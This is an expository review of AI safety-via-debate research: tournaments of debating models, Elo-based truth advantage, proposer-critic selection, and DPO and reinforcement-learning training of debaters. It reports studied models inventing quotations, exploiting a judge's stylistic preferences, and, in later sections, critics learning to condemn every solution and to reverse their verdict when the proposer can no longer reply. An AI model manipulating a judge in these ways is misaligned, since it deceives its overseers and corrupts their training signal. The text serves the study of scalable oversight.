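To compare many levels of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues set up 20 debaters. Seven were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3, with different amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refinement. The debaters competed in a Swiss tournament, in which each player faces opponents with similar results so far. Each debater played four matches on 291 questions, and in every match each debater argued both sides of every question.

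The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

ω = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

They chose the ratings that made these predictions fit the observed win rates as closely as possible. They also gave every debater two further ratings, E^C for defending correct answers and E^I for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the honest copy plays at E^C and the dishonest copy at E^I, so the formula predicts a judge accuracy of

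1 / (1 + 10^((E^I − E^C)/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between a model's ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. More persuasive debaters therefore improve accuracy only if the rating for correct answers rises more. Suppose a model is rated 150 when it defends correct answers and 50 when it defends incorrect ones. The truth advantage is 100 points, and the honest copy wins 64 percent of the time. If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, the judge is still right 64 percent of the time. If it instead adds 150 points to the honest side and 50 to the dishonest side, the truth advantage grows to 200 points and accuracy rises to 76 percent.

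In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger truth advantage. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, even though GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

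For the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The entire story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The estimate for people who had the entire story comes from the original QuALITY annotators. By these figures, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story.

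The researchers selected 21 human judges from a pool of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because that would have required the answer key. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds (p = 0.048). Being able to question the debaters made no difference to accuracy in debate. This surprised the researchers, because judges could have used their questions to resolve doubts.

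People also had a good sense of when they were right. When they judged finished transcripts, discarding verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 percent.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a person to the wrong answer. In 67 percent of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further. But the experiment is also a weaker test of dishonesty, because a model that misses decisive quotations probably also misses the most misleading ones when it argues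 for the wrong answer.

Longer debates did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped noticeably after the second. Debate's success here therefore did not come from the mechanism Irving and colleagues proposed, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute to a point the judge can check.

The evidence that persuasiveness helps human judges is weaker than the evidence that it helps model judges. In a separate experiment with 32 other questions, people judged debates by two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). The judges were less accurate than with the main debater, rated 141, but about equally accurate with both of the others, despite the 139-point gap between those two. The ratings came from model judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive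 than models do.

### Why more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

As N increased, selection made consultants more persuasive mainly when they defended the incorrect answer. Judge accuracy fell because consultants were equally likely to defend either answer. Khan and colleagues attribute this pattern to training on human ratings, which already makes models argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. Selection can therefore improve incorrect arguments more, by discarding the many weak ones and keeping the rare persuasive one.

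In debate, the same models and the same kind of selection produced the opposite trend. This is good evidence that the opponent matters, but arithmetic explains part of the decline in accuracy in consultancy. If the judge accepts consultants' answers 90 percent of the time on average, accuracy cannot exceed 60 percent, because even a judge who accepts every correct answer must also accept 80 percent of the incorrect ones. This limit doesn't apply to a debate between two copies of a model, because one copy wins whenever the other loses.

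How far accuracy declines therefore depends on how readily the judge agrees with the consultant. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, pointed out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. In their own experiment, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time before they trained the consultants to persuade it. They corrected this tendency to agree by training the judge on human verdicts. The corrected judge's accuracy did not clearly change as consultants became more persuasive, but it rose by four percentage points when they trained debaters to win.

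Debate therefore still outperforms consultancy despite the criticism, but by less than the model results suggest. Its lead was 22 points with the model judge and 10 points with human judges, who are less inclined to agree with whoever is talking to them.

### What the persuasiveness trend can support

Dan Valentine, one of the study's authors, said in an online discussion that "persuasive" meant only a higher win rate in debate. A debater can therefore become more persuasive by presenting better evidence, and many did. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often invented quotations. The study shows that selecting for the judge's approval can raise accuracy when a good quotation is the best way to win approval, but it provides little information about tasks where a rhetorical trick works better than evidence.

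Valentine also agreed with a critic that QuALITY with a hidden story is a narrow test, and said that the link between ratings and accuracy had not been tested on anything else. The team had earlier tried debates without hidden text. When GPT-4 debaters argued about general-knowledge questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone. Valentine did not consider these failures strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks on the experiments and had not trained any models.

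Arnesen and colleagues noted that the trend of accuracy rising with persuasiveness is ambiguous among models at the level of GPT-4. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which model it used, so much of the overall trend comes from comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, which differ from it in much more than optimization pressure. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness among versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that differed only in N, but GPT-4-Turbo stopped gaining beyond N = 16. Khan and colleagues suspected that they had set the randomness too high at N = 32, which would mean the setup caused the plateau. Either way, the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues under stronger optimization pressure.

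The hardest objection to answer is that developers had trained every debater to be honest, and such models tend to concede when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly to avoid this, because a long story usually contains some quotation that seems to support a tempting wrong answer. Concessions were therefore rarer than on other tests, such as mathematics, where the researchers expected models trained only to be helpful to debate better.

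Choosing suitable questions makes debaters concede openly less often, but it cannot remove the subtler handicap that Carro and colleagues found in models arguing against their own views. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer in the tournament may therefore come from the debaters' training as well as from the difficulty of lying. Khan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models.

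### Measuring the truth advantage directly

The comparison with consultancy has a flaw of its own. A judge who always hears both sides will usually do better than one who hears only the wrong side half of the time, whatever the quality of the debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed to stop comparing judge accuracy and to measure how much a method rewards telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

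ASD = log p_T − log p_F,

where p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. In a debate between identical models that write simultaneously, they do add up to 1, since the judge sees the same transcript either way, and the measure then carries the same information as the judge's score.

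The agent score difference is zero, as it should be, for a judge who always defers to the AI, the case that Julian Michael raised against open consultancy. Such a judge can be highly accurate, but accepts true and false answers alike with probability 1, so the AI would have received the same reward for a lie. The measure also compares the rewards for arguing each side, so there is no need to decide whether a consultant should choose its own side, the question that divided Roger and Michael.

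In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, without a calculator. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. For the reported scores, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score to avoid infinite values. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage, and this advantage was larger when agents were more persuasive overall. Consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments.

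Here the debaters had no hidden text, so the result extends Khan and colleagues' trend to a different kind of gap. But the agents differed mainly in ability, not in how heavily their arguments were optimized. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also warned that their measure, like earlier debate experiments, relies on models that role-play dishonesty when told to. If the models do this badly, p_F is too low and the truth advantage looks larger than it is.

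### Selecting solutions that survive a critic

In Khan and colleagues' procedure, each debater optimized against a stock reply rather than a strong opponent's reply. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment removed this shortcut in 2026. They also let the model propose its own answer instead of assigning it one of two. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer writes a rebuttal. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. One debater is always arguing for a falsehood, because the critic must attack even a correct solution and the proposer must defend even a wrong one.

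The researchers measured proposer accuracy, how often the selected solution was correct, regardless of the judge's decision. For each problem they generated a tree of 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge answered "yes" or "no" at the end of every branch, and its probability of "yes" was the proposer's score.

The selection runs from the ends of the tree back to its root:

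1. For each solution, give more weight to the critiques that lower the judge's score the most.
2. Average the judge's scores with these weights. The result is the solution's value against an optimized critic.
3. Rank the solutions by value and give more weight to those at the top.
4. Add up the weights of the correct solutions, which gives proposer accuracy.

The weights come from the definition of best-of-N. Suppose that the proposer draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and keeps the one with the highest value. If rank N is the best, the probability of ending up with the solution at rank r is

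(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. With a pool of 50 and a single draw, each solution has a 2 percent chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top solution has an 18 percent chance and the top five together have a 65 percent chance. The critic's weights follow the same formula with the ranking reversed. Researchers can therefore change the pressure on either player without generating new text. As both pressures grow, the proposer ends up with the solution that does best against its most damaging critique, matching the "there is" and "for all" pattern of the 2018 proposal.

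The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning turned off to save money, and the main judge was the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B. Even so, a complete tree for one problem took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500. The 28 problems came from three tests covering competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal mathematical proofs in the Lean language (miniF2F). The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved in more than 5 but at most 60 percent of attempts, so that selection could help.

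Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval made the proposer win more often on the programming problems but made its solutions less accurate. This is judge hacking without any training. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems and helped on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean. To check whether extra text explained the gains, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but not on Lean.

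However, optimizing the critic by picking the most damaging of ten critiques was not significantly more useful than taking an ordinary critique from a prompted model. In a follow-up, a researcher found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and rebuttals helped a lot, while picking the strongest ones added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the gain from debate in these experiments may therefore come from a less noisy score rather than from a contest between two optimized players.

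In one programming problem, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. One critique tested several small cases, found no mismatch, and left the proposer with a 59 percent chance of winning. Another used a centre with two branches of one step each, where the formula gives 6, and gave the right answer as 4. This reduced the proposer's chance to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5, so the formula and the critique are both wrong. The first step from the centre always reaches one endpoint, and the walk then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation, and selecting critiques for the judge's approval does not favour a true calculation over an equally persuasive false one.

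The experiment used only ten programming problems, which is enough to show that selection against a weak judge can reduce accuracy and that a critic can prevent this, but not that optimizing the critic is useless. A stronger critic helped on five of the problems, because it could find counterexamples that a weaker one missed, and hurt on another, because even the best critique contained no counterexample. When the researchers resampled the problems, solutions and critiques to estimate the uncertainty, they could not tell whether the average effect was real. The general pattern also held on 30 randomly chosen problems, so it is less likely to be a result of how the first ten were selected. But the answers to all of these problems can be checked automatically, and Arcadia Alignment is mainly concerned with questions whose answers cannot.

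### Can selection stand in for training?

These results are relevant to debate as a training method only if selecting arguments has similar effects to training a model to produce them. Valentine called best-of-N "a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL [reinforcement learning] training", but added that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider range of ratings.

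Best-of-N sampling can make any particular argument at most N times as likely as it was before. If a model finds a highly effective trick in one of 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will have it available in about one of every 625 turns. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward the trick whenever it appears until the model uses it all the time, and can carry it over from one question to the next. Valentine expected that debaters who knew they were facing a model judge would try "weird adversarial strategies", and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine thought this would not count heavily against debate, because the language models of the time were much easier to manipulate in such ways than people.

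Arcadia Alignment defended the approximation against the objection that ten or twenty samples amount to a single step of training. One training step changes a model only slightly, but with best-of-N the researchers examine the selected outputs directly, and in these experiments selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. In some cases it also produced judge hacking, so it can reveal at least one of the problems that training causes. The researchers concluded that a debate format should succeed under best-of-N before anyone pays to train with it, though success would not guarantee that training works. They acknowledged that because their method treats each question separately, it cannot detect a trick that works on the judge across many questions.

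Best-of-N sampling may be too strict a test for ruling out debate formats. If a critic almost never finds a counterexample, selecting among its samples will rarely produce one, but training might teach the critic to find them. The test is more useful as a warning, because a format that already favors wrong answers when the most persuasive of ten samples is chosen is unlikely to become safer under stronger optimization.

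*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in later experiments, self-play training made judges more accurate. It also reports that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters trained this way learned to hack the judge.

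## Training debaters to win from assigned sides

Best-of-N sampling selects persuasive arguments that a model can already write. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it writes different arguments. Researchers at Anthropic in 2023 and at New York University in 2024 trained debaters to win when arguing for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. Training made the Anthropic debaters more persuasive but did not clearly make the judge more accurate. At New York University, training made the debaters more persuasive and the judge more accurate, but the debaters' rebuttals seemed to contribute almost nothing.

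### What training can do that selection cannot

A common measure of how far optimization has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the optimized model, researchers take the logarithm of how much likelier that output has become, and then average over outputs. For best-of-N sampling, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the distance as

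KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 16, the distance is about 1.8. Because it grows with the logarithm of N, reaching 10 would take about 60,000 candidates for every speech. In reinforcement learning, each small update starts where the last one ended, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the distance keeps growing as training continues. The same study found that reinforcement learning has to move a model further than best-of-N does to produce the same gain, or the same damage from over-optimization. The relation between the score being optimized and true quality was similar for both methods, which gives some support for using selection to preview the effects of training. However, the study optimized answers against a reward model, with no opponent.

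Training is a harder test of debate than best-of-N because it can spread a trick from one question to others and can make models less likely to concede when they are assigned the wrong answer. If concessions lose, training makes them rarer, while best-of-N can only choose among the arguments the model already writes.

### Anthropic's single-speech debates

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training versions of Claude 2 as both debater and judge. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, so it could only anticipate objections. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a tool marked which quotations matched the story.

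Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its assigned answer minus the logit for the opposing answer. Logits are the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a judge that considers answer A four times as likely as answer B gives A's debater 1.39 and B's debater −1.39. Both debaters were the same model, so every debate reinforced one of its speeches and discouraged the other. Radhakrishnan also added a score from a general preference model but later found it unnecessary.

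In initial experiments with a fixed judge, the debater learned to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would begin by conceding that the correct one might seem right at first glance, then claim that the passage better supported its own answer. Radhakrishnan solved this problem by training the judge, alongside the debater, to predict the correct answer from the two speeches. This solution requires questions with known answers, at least during the judge's training.

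After 50 steps, the debaters won more often than their earlier versions did, and adding best-of-N sampling raised their ratings further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and judged that the model was getting better at finding evidence for whichever answer it was assigned. The trained judge's accuracy on 500 new questions, averaged over all the debaters, rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed at about 67 percent even after training on the same questions.

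That improvement came from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared debaters of different strength, each arguing against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend. Radhakrishnan thought the most likely reason was the models' limited ability, and did not consider the result much evidence against debate.

One published debate between copies of the strongest debater shows how training for both sides can leave accuracy unchanged. The debaters were asked where a character named Dan takes another character, Blote. The correct answer is a prison, although Dan has led Blote to expect a factory for time machines. The debater defending the factory gave three verified quotations, including Blote's remark on arrival that this must be the assembly area. Its opponent quoted the description of a barred door, which points to the prison, but the quotation-checking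 tool, which was strict enough to reject a quotation for an innocent mistake, marked it as unverified. The dishonest debater had found real evidence that looked good out of context, and the honest debater had failed to present better evidence in a form the judge could trust.

The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because with 500 questions and an accuracy near 75 percent, each debater's margin of error is about four points in either direction. The single-speech format is a less likely explanation, because the New York University group later found a rising trend in debates of that kind.

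### A fixed judge and a small debater

Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so its confidence had to be a reliable reward from the start. GPT-4-Turbo was too confident when they asked it for probabilities. Training it on human verdicts, which stopped it from habitually agreeing with consultants, also addressed this because the training target included the human judges' confidence. The training data were 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. About a tenth of the human verdicts were wrong. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote out. A calibrated judge is right in, for example, 70 percent of the cases where it reports 70 percent confidence.

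The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in a version that could read an entire story. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the rest using best-of-32 sampling. One side in each debate defended a wrong answer, so the model also had skilled dishonest speeches to learn from. The researchers mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model could still follow instructions.

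In the new debates, the two debaters wrote opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then each wrote a second speech. The judge then gave its confidence in each answer. The debaters learned only from the judge's confidence, whether they were defending the correct answer or a wrong one.

### From two speeches to a change in the weights

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to train a model to favour the better one. They chose it over standard reinforcement learning because it was easier to implement and tune. They produced the pairs with what they call branching rollouts, in which one debater, the target, writes two versions of each speech while its opponent writes one. The target's two opening speeches split the debate into two branches, and it writes two second speeches in each branch,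 which makes four complete transcripts for the judge.

Suppose the target writes two alternative openings defending answer A. The first quotes a passage that supports A, and its two debates leave the judge 80 and 70 percent confident in A. The second only asserts that A is right, and its two debates end at 50 and 40 percent. The reward for an opening is the average of the judge's final confidence across its two debates, so the first gets r₀ = 0.75 and the second gets r₁ = 0.45. The second speeches form two more pairs, 80 against 70 and 50 against 40, and the reward for each speech is the judge's confidence at the end of its own debate.

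Standard DPO would record only that the first opening was better. Arnesen and colleagues converted the rewards into a target probability, which also reflects how much better it was:

P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how strongly a difference in reward affects P. Here the difference is 0.30, so P = σ(2.1), or about 0.89. If the judge's confidence had differed by only one percentage point, P would have been about 0.52, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the pair.

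The model's own preference between the two speeches, y₀ and y₁, is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]).

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained would write speech y, given the question, the story and the debate so far. π_ref(y) is the same probability for a fixed reference copy. Each ratio measures how much more likely a speech has become since training began. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy. Before the first update the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and P_θ is 0.5.

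The main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's preference:

−P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ).

The loss is smallest when P_θ equals P. Training on the pair makes the words of the first opening more probable and those of the second less probable. The strength of each update is proportional to P − P_θ, which is 0.39 at the start. The updates weaken as P_θ approaches 0.89, when the odds of writing the first opening instead of the second would have risen about 67-fold. A larger β would reach the same target with a smaller change in these odds, so it keeps the model closer to its starting point.

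The main loss depends only on the ratio of the two speeches' probabilities, so the model could reduce it by making both speeches less likely, as long as the worse one's probability fell faster. A small additional term therefore rewards the model for making the better speech more likely. Training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network, and leaves the original weights fixed. Every question uses the same adapters, so learning to quote a telling passage from one story can affect speeches about others.

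Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer. If that answer were false, the calculation would be the same, and the model would learn to argue more convincingly for something false.

### What the training achieved

Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, trained on them, and collected another 7,512 from the improved model. They then went back to the imitation-trained model and trained it on both sets. To measure progress, they compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The imitation-trained model won 31 percent of debates against other checkpoints, and the fully trained model won 67 percent. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the imitation-trained one 82.5 percent of the time.

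Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points between the same two models, or about 17 verdicts on the test's 433 questions. That difference is too small to produce the reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁶, which presumably comes from many debates about the same questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these stories than about new ones.

The consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge accepted their answers about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but its accuracy stayed flat. The judge being too agreeable cannot explain this, because a judge that accepts half of all consultants' answers could in principle be right every time.

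### What the comparison with consultancy isolates

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge hears the case for both answers, can compare them directly, and reads each debater's response to the other. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two setups with the same trained consultants. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote.

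The table gives judge accuracy over all checkpoints. To estimate how difficult the questions were, the researchers asked the imitation-trained debater which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one on 66 percent of them.

| Format | All questions | Debater would choose correctly | Debater would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
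| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Comparing single with ensembled consultancy shows the value of having evidence for both answers. Suppose the judge is 80 percent confident in A after hearing the consultant for A, and 70 percent confident in B after hearing the consultant for B. If it judges the two separately, it accepts both answers and is wrong about one. Since 70 percent confidence in B means 30 percent in A, averaging gives A 55 percent. Averaging cancels the judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking, and lets a strong case on one side outweigh a weak one on the other.

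Double consultancy introduces direct comparison, which adds another three points, and moving from there to debate adds two more. This last step combines two changes, since debaters can read and answer each other and have trained against an opponent, while the consultants trained alone. Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore appear without any exchange between the two sides.

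Debate and double consultancy are practically tied on questions where the model would have picked the correct answer, but debate leads by 3.7 points where it would have picked the wrong one. Judge accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill on both groups of questions. The rise on the second, harder group partly answers the objection that truth wins only because models are bad at defending what they do not believe, since the model preferred the false answer there. But the side a model chooses to defend is only a rough sign of what it believes, and at 65.7 percent accuracy, the judge still accepted many false answers.

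### Better evidence, but little use for rebuttals

The final debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the imitation-trained model did. The final consultant quoted 70 percent fewer than its own starting model, although this decline was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98 percent of what it quoted had already appeared in its first. Unlike a consultant, a debater faces an opponent whose quotations make an unsupported claim look weaker, so it has a reason to find evidence.

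Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same speeches to check whether the models had merely learned the quirks of one judge. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across checkpoints. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge used in training. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, so a high correlation does not rule out tricks that work on both.

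The results give less support to refutation, the mechanism that Irving and colleagues expected to make debate work. The researchers trained separate models for debates with one speech per side, in which neither debater could answer the other. The judge was as accurate on these as on the two-speech debates, and again became more accurate as the debaters improved. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from additional rounds.

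The second speeches often look like refutations. In a debate over whether a family is travelling together to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money, each debater says that the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of what a character said. A judge that cannot read the story cannot tell from the accusation which debater is right. Arnesen and colleagues could not determine whether the debaters were failing to produce useful rebuttals or the judge was failing to use them. An 8-billion-parameter model may be poor at refutation, and a good quotation in the opening speech may already settle many questions about a story.

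Competition during training still seems able to produce more useful arguments, even when neither side answers the other. In the one-speech format, the judge sees two independently written speeches in both debate and double consultancy. At the start of training, it was equally accurate on both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. The two setups differed only in that a debater's reward depended on how its speech compared with an opposing one.

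If the judge gains mainly from better evidence on both sides, the benefit is narrower than the one debate is meant to provide. Debate should then help when the decisive evidence is easy to show, such as a sentence in a story. It offers less reassurance when exposing a falsehood requires following a line of reasoning and finding the mistake in it.

### How strong a test it was

These debaters were more fully optimized than any selected with best-of-N, because training changed the models themselves and rewarded them equally for winning with false answers. The training was modest, however, with two rounds of data collection, about 15,000 pairs in all, and a loss designed to keep the model near its starting point. Arnesen and colleagues thought that larger models and more compute could produce much more persuasive debaters. They took the rising trend as a sign that further training would help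 the judge, but did not rule out that stronger models would find ways to confuse it, including with obfuscated arguments.

The debaters were also much less capable than the GPT-4-Turbo judge, although debate is intended for debaters who are more capable than their judge. Their only advantage was that they could read the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledged that hiding text from the judge may be a poor substitute for a difference in reasoning ability, and that they had tested only reading comprehension.

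In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the researchers, described another gap. Debate had made the supervisor more accurate, but the goal is to make the trained model more accurate. Michael expected reaching that goal to require about as much investment as companies put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, because current models were not very good at debating or judging. Training with assigned sides cannot show whether the model becomes more truthful, since the model never chooses an answer. In later training runs, including those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes its own solution and researchers check whether it is correct.

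## Reinforcement learning when the debater chooses its own answer

In 2026, two teams trained language models on a game in which one player writes its own solution to a mathematics problem and the other attacks it. The solutions became more accurate in both experiments, but the attacking player also learned to manipulate the judge. Google DeepMind's training worked only after the researchers limited how much that player could write.

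### The proposer–critic game

The Google DeepMind version, by Kenton and colleagues, has the same roles as the experiments by Arcadia Alignment: a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. The judge's weights stay frozen, and it votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. A single vote is noisy, so the researchers run the judge eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic gets the rest, so each can gain only at the other's expense. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

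One model plays both roles under different prompts and reasons privately before each turn. For each problem, the researchers pick a turn at random, have the model write several versions of it, continue the debate from each version to a verdict, and train the model on the resulting rewards. They know the correct answer but use it only to check the effects of training, not to set the reward. Arnesen and colleagues had used a similar branching method, but on a reading task with assigned answers, and they had measured judge accuracy.

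Wells, Velja and colleagues ran the other experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They had first considered letting both debaters propose solutions, but two copies of a model often arrived at essentially the same solution, and then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter. Making one of them the critic guarantees a disagreement.

The proposer is free to tell the truth, but the critic earns a reward only when the judge votes against the solution, even a correct one. The critic therefore now has the incentive to argue against the truth, and the proposer can learn to do so too if convincing wrong solutions earn reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead lets the critic agree or disagree with the solution.

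### Why the proposer's accuracy matters most

After training, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first response, because the critic and the judge exist to produce a training signal. The main measure is therefore proposer accuracy, as it was in the best-of-N experiments by Arcadia Alignment. A judge that makes many mistakes may still be good enough to improve that accuracy.

Training depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the proposer writes four correct and four wrong solutions, the average reward is 0.125. Correct solutions average 0.075 above that and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training still favours the correct ones, even though the judge rejects most of them. If the judge rejected everything, all eight would get the same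 reward and the proposer would learn nothing. If it accepted wrong solutions more readily than correct ones, training would make the proposer less accurate.

### Critics that condemned every solution

Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for both debaters and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition math problems. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic responded once. The longer version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final turn for the critic.

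They compared these debates with two kinds of training that had no critic. In the first, which they called consultancy, the judge saw only the solution, and they expected it to perform worst. In the second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They expected RLVR, which needs an answer key, to do best.

Proposer accuracy on problems held back from training rose in all four cases. With the Llama judge, both debate formats ended up between the floor and the ceiling. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the four curves no longer separated. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

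The judge, however, became less accurate. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell more slowly and less severely. When Wells and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in extremely harsh terms, whether or not it contained a mistake. They called these attacks spurious critiques. In the longer debates, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

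The critic learned to lie from the reward, much as the model that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became misleading. Neither had been instructed to deceive. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic for a rejection even when the solution was correct and gave it the last word. They suggested penalizing a critic when the proposer can identify its critique as spurious, or having both players write their closing statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the format robust or only lead to subtler tricks.

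The gains in proposer accuracy are preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, so some of the differences between formats could be due to chance, although the researchers said their other runs looked similar. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They did not test an untrained critic for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the gains came from training the critic.

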